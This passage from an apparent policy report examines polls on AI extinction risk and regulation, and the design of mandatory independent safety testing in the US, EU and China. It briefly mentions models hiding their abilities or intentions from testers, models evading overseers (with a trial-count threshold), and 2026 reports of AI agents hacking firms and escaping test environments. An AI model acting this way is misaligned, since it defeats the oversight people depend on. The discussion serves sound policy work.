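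The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Respondents chose between broad ranges, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The largest shift was among the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and the other eight did not change theirs.

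The three sets of studies found changes of similar size once their scales are made comparable.

| Study | What people saw | Measure | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, first experiment | An article or video | Chance that AI causes extinction within a century | From 13.5% to 20.3% | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third study | Five headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 points higher than the control group | 6% |
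| Harvard event | An hour of talk and discussion | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | From 50.5% to 56.9% | 6% |

An hour with a leading advocate thus changed the beliefs of a self-selected audience about as much as a few headlines changed those of ordinary participants. The Harvard audience may have had less room to change, since many arrived convinced. All three results suggest that brief exposure slightly changes beliefs about the danger. Priorities may be harder to change, since neither of Coleman and colleagues' lessons led people to give extinction a higher priority. None of these studies asked people to rank regulation, research, education and self-regulation before and after the exposure.

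### When people hear both sides

Opinion might change more if people had time to hear opposing arguments. Researchers can test this with a deliberative poll, in which they survey a random sample, give participants balanced material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s, and that average opinions often change substantially.

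There seems to be no deliberative poll on AI extinction risk. The nearest substitute is a series of surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in which people read a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before giving their view. Experts from each side of the debate check the material. The questionnaire for one of these surveys, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the wording and results for a proposal to require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before use. The government or an approved third party would run the tests. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against.

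| Argument | Side | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 40% | 84% |
| Government should prevent harm, not just react to it | For | 39% | 83% |
| Federal officials could build their own bias into the tests | Against | 25% | 69% |
| The private sector acts faster and has already promised to test | Against | 22% | 64% |
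| Testing would slow innovation and raise costs for consumers | Against | 20% | 60% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | Against | 19% | 59% |

After considering the arguments, 79% favoured the mandatory tests and 20% opposed them. Since 64% found the case for self-regulation convincing, at least 43% (64 + 79 − 100) must have found it convincing and still supported the tests. These people may have appreciated what companies do well without wanting to rely on them. The most convincing argument against the tests was about biased officials, which fits Americans' low confidence in the government as a regulator of AI.

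Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 70% gave it more than 5. At least 9% of respondents therefore favoured the proposal but rated it no better than tolerable. Support was lowest among independents, at 63%, compared with 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats.

A large majority expressed support after hearing a serious case for leaving testing to the industry. The survey asked for support only at the end, so it cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Support also barely changed over time; the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the earlier figure as 81%. Support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell more, from 81% to 74%, so views on international rules may be less settled.

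The 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters also came closer to extinction risk. Respondents were told that some experts fear AI programs that humans cannot control and that cause massive harm, while others consider this exaggerated. The Program for Public Consultation reported that about three-quarters wanted the United States to work towards an international organisation with intrusive powers over large AI projects that could cause harm across borders. In Navigator Research's poll, only 21% picked an international body. This again suggests that people accept such a body more readily for a specific danger than for AI in general.

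Actual deliberations have mostly dealt with other questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a state law on AI in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. Control groups of 273 and 67 people let the researchers separate the effects of deliberation from those of outside events. This is the right design for measuring whether opinions change, but people can judge a rule on hiring software without having any view on extinction.

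A workshop in Taiwan in December 2024 measured opinions on five statements about AI regulation before and after discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that disagreement, measured by the spread of answers, fell by 25% on one statement but by only 5% on another.

Citizens' assemblies usually produce proposals instead of percentages. In November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals on AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Such a list shows what people could agree on after discussion, but not how many changed their minds about who should regulate AI.

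### Same public, different question

The alternative a poll offers affects people's answers more than most other features of the poll. Each of these pairs of results comes from similar questions that differ in one main way.

| What changed | First result | Second result | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task: judging urgency or choosing two top issues (May–June 2026) | AI regulation is extremely or very urgent: 77% | AI is one of two top issues: 6% | 71 |
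| The alternative (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Ban instead of no regulation: 63% | Ban instead of guardrails: 21% | 42 |
| The pollster and sample (summer 2023) | Agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, YouGov: 70% | Same statement, Rethink Priorities: 59% | 11 |
| The sample (Pauketat and colleagues, late 2024) | Ban on sentient AI, matched panels: 66% | Same ban, Prolific: 57% | 9 |
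| Arguments for each side (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | Cybersecurity standards without arguments: 68% | With arguments: 64% | 4 |

Even the differences of 9 to 11 points between samples are too small to erase government's usual lead over companies in American polls.

Disagreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement is a poor measure of opposition to regulation. The statement mentions AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and this comparison put some people off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes one person who wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Someone who rejects the comparison may still want strict rules. Others disagreed because they thought AI was not yet a threat (21.6% of those who disagreed) or would stay under human control (8.8%).

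Wording can also make one answer look unreasonable. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that more than 75% of people in a British survey wanted government or independent regulators, "rather than private companies alone", to oversee AI safety. The word "alone" makes the company option sound extreme, and people who prefer co-regulation can also choose the majority answer. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of US voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". A voter who cares only about jobs would also call such a plan important.

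Offering a joint option draws people away from both government regulation and company self-regulation. A survey by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, let people choose regulation by governments and technology companies together, and this was the most common answer in every country surveyed except Taiwan. YouGov's July 2023 question for US voters had no such option, so some of the 57% who chose government regulation would probably have preferred a joint arrangement. Government's large lead in that poll therefore does not mean that people want companies to have no role.

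Polls rarely state what regulation would cost. The drawback they usually mention is slower development, which many people do not see as a loss, since most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. The Maryland survey is better because it mentioned costs that companies would pass on to consumers, though not how large those costs might be. At least 39% of respondents (60 + 79 − 100) found the cost argument convincing and still favoured mandatory testing.

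### Do campaigners' polls exaggerate?

Many of the polls on AI regulation come from groups that campaign for it. The AI Policy Institute produces the most, and the Future of Life Institute has called for a pause. On similar questions, these groups' figures are generally no higher than those of universities and commercial pollsters, which suggests that they aren't inflating support.

| Question | Campaigning sponsor | Other pollster |
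|---|---|---|
| Government or companies? | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 62% to 24% on who leads safety standards | Verasight, June 2026: 49% to 15% on who has the final say |
| Safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 71% | Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025: 79% |
| A new federal agency for AI | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August 2023: 56% | Program for Public Consultation, February 2024: over 70% |

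Part of the difference comes from people without an opinion. Among those who took a side in the first row, 72% chose the government in the AI Policy Institute's poll and 77% in Verasight's. The Program for Public Consultation reports almost nobody as undecided, which raises the level of support it finds. The questions also differ, but nothing in the table suggests that the majority for regulation is a product of polling by campaigners. In Annenberg's probability-based panel, 68% said the government had done too little, which is consistent with this.

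Polls in places with competitive elections offer another comparison. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February 2026 and reported that they wanted guardrails on AI. Voice of the People, which was not campaigning about AI, surveyed more than 40,000 Americans on 14 policy topics, many of them in competitive states and districts. It also found large majorities for AI safety tests and a federal agency.

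Sponsors have more influence over which questions people answer and which results make the headline. A group that wants a pause can ask people to choose between a pause and no regulation, then publish only that result. The AI Policy Institute did ask that question, but it also published the much lower support for a ban when guardrails were the alternative.

It is hard to find polls funded by AI companies in which the public chooses between regulation and self-regulation. The closest are broader studies, such as the 47-country one that KPMG worked on with the University of Melbourne, in which 70% said AI needs regulation. KPMG sells advice on using AI, so a sponsor's hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain that figure.

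In November 2025, Meta and other companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, worked with Stanford to organise a deliberation among 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants wanted AI agents to ask for approval before important steps, and wanted people to know when they are dealing with an agent. The guiding questions were about how people should use agents and where they find them valuable, so participants could ask companies for better safeguards, but the published findings do not cover whether a government should require them.

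## What do the rankings imply for policy design?

Polls are a fairly good guide to who should have power over dangerous AI systems, but a poor guide to how to test them. Most Americans want the law to require safety tests, prefer outsiders to run them and want the government to be able to act on the results. US federal policy relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies. The EU has binding powers that it has only begun to use, and China's binding rules mainly serve other purposes. A US law that followed public opinion would add some of the binding rules that federal policy lacks, but legislators would still have to decide who pays for the tests and what results should stop a release.

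### What governments do now

| | Binding rules | Safety research | Public education | Companies' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No duty to test; export controls on particular models | A secret test of hacking ability | None in the June 2026 order | The main approach |
| European Union | Duty to assess and reduce severe risks, with fines | Independent experts can evaluate models for the Commission | Companies must support AI literacy among staff | A voluntary code that helps show compliance |
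| China | Security assessment before a public launch | A national framework that covers loss of control | AI lessons in schools | Voluntary safety commitments |

The American approach starts from an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence. It also does not call for a test of whether humans could lose control of a model, the danger most directly linked to extinction.

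Ten days later, the Commerce Department took much stronger action by applying export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public use until July. OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the action against Anthropic followed a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around a model's safeguards, and was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. An open permit system would need more than an executive order because, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out, the administration would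 have to find an existing law that allows one or get a new law from Congress.

Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll preferred a required review to a voluntary one, but few can have meant a system with as little public information as the Trump administration's AI testing framework. The administration has declined to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even which models are covered. With a published standard, a company would know what its model has to pass, and outsiders could check whether the government treats competitors alike.

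The federal testing centre in the Commerce Department also falls short of the independence and openness that people say they want. Officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained to the department that the centre had lost one leader after four days and the next after three months. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

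American states have gone further than the federal government. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the new state laws. The strictest, in Illinois, requires the largest AI developers to have a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. California will certify independent testers but won't require developers to use them, and Connecticut is trying out up to five such testers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. Another federal proposal would override some state laws, although half of voters in the June poll wanted states to be free to regulate until Congress acts.

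The EU is closer to what people in the polls ask for. In August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained new powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or send in independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

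In practice, much of the system is co-regulation. A company that follows a voluntary code of practice is presumed to comply with the law (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The code requires independent evaluations only where companies can find qualified assessors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists Meta and Chinese developers among those that had not signed it. The European Commission describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice", ahead of formal powers. Campaigners and researchers want more checking, and warn in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

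These powers may soon face their first real test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Meanwhile, the EU has relaxed other parts of the law. It has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says companies must now support AI literacy among their staff but no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it. Training employees to use AI is also very different from teaching the public about extinction risk.

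Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do not require an assessment of a dangerous system kept inside a laboratory. A national framework from September 2025 covers loss of control, but only as guidance. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Since autumn 2025, schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year, mainly to build skills.

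This mix resembles what Chinese participants wanted in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where they strongly preferred government-written rules but barely preferred safety to innovation. Policy may have shaped those opinions as much as it followed them, so the match is weak evidence that the Chinese government responds to its public on AI.

### The case for following public opinion

Everyone has a claim to a say in how much AI extinction risk to accept, because everyone would bear it. A practical argument for considering public opinion is that rules people accept are easier to enforce and last longer. Political scientists have evidence for both effects, though nearly all of it comes from other kinds of law.

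Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is the classic study of compliance. Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday laws, such as those on speeding and shoplifting, and questioned 804 of them again a year later. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of getting caught. But a testing law would apply to the people who run a handful of AI companies, and their incentives differ from those of drivers.

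Public opinion can affect companies too. For *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills in four countries. Pressure from local communities and campaigners helped explain why some mills cut pollution further than the law required. But neighbours can see and smell a mill's pollution, whereas the public won't know about a bad test result if an AI company hides it. Public pressure can therefore help enforce a testing law only if the results are published.

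Evidence from past reforms suggests that popularity alone doesn't make a policy last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik followed American reforms meant to benefit the general public. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but Congress later created many new ones. Airline deregulation, enacted in 1978, survived partly because it transformed the industry and gave new companies a reason to defend it. By this reasoning, a testing law would last longer if it created groups that depend on it, such as accredited testers or insurers that rely on their findings.

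Support from both parties should also help a policy last. Donald Trump campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and then did so. A law requiring testing would be harder to undo than an order, and neither party would have much to gain from repealing it, since mandatory testing had equal support among Democrats and Republicans in June 2026.

### Objections and replies

A poll can't show whether a rule would work. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, 79% favoured mandatory tests for AI programs that make important decisions, but that doesn't show whether testers could catch a model that hides its abilities. Kalkar and colleagues warn that reliable methods do not yet exist for some of the questions testers will have to answer. A useless test could even do harm if a pass reassured people whose worries were justified.

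The usual view is that voters choose the goal and leave the method to experts. For example, people want the brakes on their cars tested, even if they don't know how to test them. This works well for deciding who should have authority, a question on which public opinion is fairly stable, but it assumes that experts have a method to choose. Where they don't have one, public support for testing is an argument for more safety research.

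The public may also misjudge how large the risk is. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by danger. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. Public estimates of AI risk are no better founded, since Americans in one survey gave AI alone a higher chance of ending humanity than Americans in another survey gave all causes combined.

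Slovic did not conclude that officials should ignore the public. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, while ordinary people also cared about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe and whether those exposed had a choice. Both concerns are reasonable for AI. Experts also can't use death rates to estimate extinction risk, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The case for testing is unusually robust to errors in estimating the risk, since someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 20% can both want to find out whether a particular model is dangerous. Such errors matter much more for a ban, which is justified only if the risk is fairly high.

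Public opinion may also matter little because few voters count AI among their main concerns. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate law in several rich democracies, found that business usually got its way on subjects that voters ignored, and did so less often once they paid attention. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes in US policy and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect of their own after accounting for those of wealthy people and organised interests. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

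More encouragingly, Page and Robert Shapiro found in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) that when American opinion and policy both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Both results can be true, because average and wealthy citizens often want the same thing, and average citizens then get it without having caused it. On AI, whether the public gets the policies it wants may depend mainly on how much the companies resist, since they are the organised interest with the most at stake.

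Attention to AI has also grown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. This is the best sign so far that AI can move votes. But data centres can raise household electricity bills, and a Congress elected on that complaint might address the bills without addressing extinction risk.

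The last objection is economic. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) adds that even a voluntary review could become a barrier that favours established companies, which can withstand the delay. These are commentators' predictions, and neither includes a measurement of the loss.

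Legislators can reduce some of these drawbacks. They can spare small companies by covering only the largest developers, as Illinois does. They can also apply the rule to anyone who sells in their market, as the EU does, so that foreign companies get no advantage there. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with. The US framework leaves them out, and a consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen.

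Most Americans say they would accept slower development in return for safety. A lead over rivals is also worth little if the leading system escapes its owner's control. The objection that delay helps rivals has more force for models that turn out to be safe, because delaying them has drawbacks and prevents no harm, but nobody knows in advance which models those are.

### Why the strategies need each other

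A law requiring AI safety tests can't work without research, industry self-regulation and public education, though surveys present these as alternatives to regulation. Researchers have to develop the tests, companies have to run them or let others do so, and voters have to care enough to keep supporting the law when it leads to unpopular decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law brings 90% of dangerous models in for testing, companies give testers full access to 80% of those, and a good test with full access detects the danger half the time. If all three steps must succeed to catch a model, the system catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, of dangerous models. The next table compares this with a voluntary scheme that brings in only 40% of them.

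| Share of dangerous models caught (invented figures) | Tests detect 50% | Tests detect 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | 36% | 54% |
| Voluntary testing | 16% | 24% |

Better tests add 18 points when testing is compulsory and 8 when it is voluntary, so the same research has more than twice the effect alongside a binding rule. A binding rule also adds more with the better tests, 30 points compared with 20 for the weaker ones.

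A ranking of the four strategies is therefore a bad guide to dividing up a budget. If 60% of people named regulation as their first choice, that would not mean 60% of the money or effort should go to it. Writing a law is cheap compared with years of research, and extra money does the most good at the weakest step. At the moment that could well be the tests, even though people seem to rank research slightly below regulation.

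The role of public education is harder to estimate. News stories and talks have shifted beliefs about AI risk only a little, and no study has tracked whether better-informed voters help keep a safety law in force. Training for AI evaluators is easier to justify. Kalkar and colleagues report that few people are qualified to evaluate advanced AI, that many of them share jobs, friends and opinions with company staff, and that nobody yet accredits them. A testing law would need courses and exams for testers long before it needed a public education campaign.

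### A testing requirement, feature by feature

Suppose a law bars companies from releasing any AI model above a set capability level until an independent body has tested it for severe dangers, including loss of control. American public opinion is much more relevant to some of the law's main features than to others.

| Feature | Public preferences | What legislators must still decide |
|---|---|---|
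| Whether testing is compulsory | Settle it: yes | Which models the law covers |
| Who tests | Constrain it: outsiders | Who appoints and supervises them |
| Who pays | Are silent, except that companies should not control the testers | Fees or taxes |
| What triggers a halt | Settle that the government can block a release, but not when | The threshold, and who must prove what |
| What companies decide | Constrain it: not the standards | Methods, repairs and appeals |

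Far more people in Gallup's survey wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government or the companies to do it. A poll by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, had a similar result. Kalkar and colleagues report that 56% of its respondents trusted independent experts to develop guardrails for AI and 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. Few respondents can have heard of such organisations before the poll described them, so the 67% is mostly a reaction to the description.

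Testers who are independent of AI developers can still depend on the government. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It suggests bringing in research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from AI developers. But these centres work under contract for the Defense Department, and in Navigator Research's poll the popular option was experts outside both government and industry. Kalkar and colleagues propose a body that approves testers and checks their work without testing anything itself. This body could be outside the government, which would be closer to what those respondents chose. Somebody would still have to appoint the people who run it, and pollsters have not asked the public who that should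 be.

No published poll appears to include a question about who should pay the testers of AI systems, but this could determine whether the testers are independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't like one agency's rating could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous, and many risky securities got top ratings. AI companies create the same incentive when they choose and pay their own testers.

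Kalkar and three colleagues propose compulsory fees that go into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the tester, and companies would pay more for larger or more complex assessments. American drug companies have paid similar fees for the review of their medicines since 1992, and the Food and Drug Administration still decides whether to approve them. All four proposers belong to organisations in the evaluation business, which would gain from a guaranteed fund, but their reasoning doesn't depend on their motives.

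Taxes would also keep companies from choosing their testers, but the testers would then depend on Congress for funding every year. Public opinion is only weak evidence about how to fund testing. The proposed foundation for the Safety Institute's parent agency had relatively little support, but it would have relied on voluntary gifts, which donors can withdraw. So people who disliked that idea might well accept compulsory fees.

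Most Americans want the federal government to be able to block an AI system that poses a risk. Every system poses some risk, so the law needs a threshold, and the polls don't supply one. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this as a developer's definition that ignores more common harms. For extinction risk, the word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because a model that has learned to hide its intentions might look harmless until it is too late to stop it.

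Suppose the law instead required evidence that a model tries to evade its overseers in fewer than 1 in 5,000 trials. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A tester would therefore need about 15,000 trials without a failure, and the result would hold in use only if the model behaved as it did in the tests. Someone has to set the 1-in-5,000 limit, but voters can't be expected to have a view on it.

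Deciding what to do when tests are inconclusive is the more political question. An unclear result leads to release if the regulator has to prove danger, but to delay if the company has to prove safety. For AI smarter than humans, most voters want companies to bear the burden of showing first that they can control it. For today's models, most preferred guardrails to a ban, so they might accept a lighter burden. In either case, a company should not be able to avoid the burden by withholding evidence, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a formal result that testers can report.

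Even if companies can't set their own standards, a law could leave them a good deal of freedom. For instance, they could choose how to repair a fault, as long as the independent body retested the model. They could also object to a request for secret information and suggest another way to answer the question, and an arbitrator would settle the dispute. Similarly, Christoph explains that under EU law a company can offer its own remedy for a severe risk, which the Commission can then make binding.

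Companies and the public are most likely to disagree about secrecy. Most Americans want the law to make companies publish their safety test results, but a full report might reveal trade secrets or teach criminals how to misuse a model. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full record to the supervising body and publishing a summary of what the testers examined, what they found and what they could not check. People who want published results might accept this, as long as the company did not write the summary.

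A test before release would also leave companies free to decide how they use a model until then. Models can be dangerous during that time, as when AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. But pollsters usually ask about testing before release, and most respondents probably assume that a model is harmless while it stays inside the company. Yearly audits like those in Illinois don't depend on a release, so they could cover some of the earlier use, but a model can go from training to heavy internal use in much less than a year.
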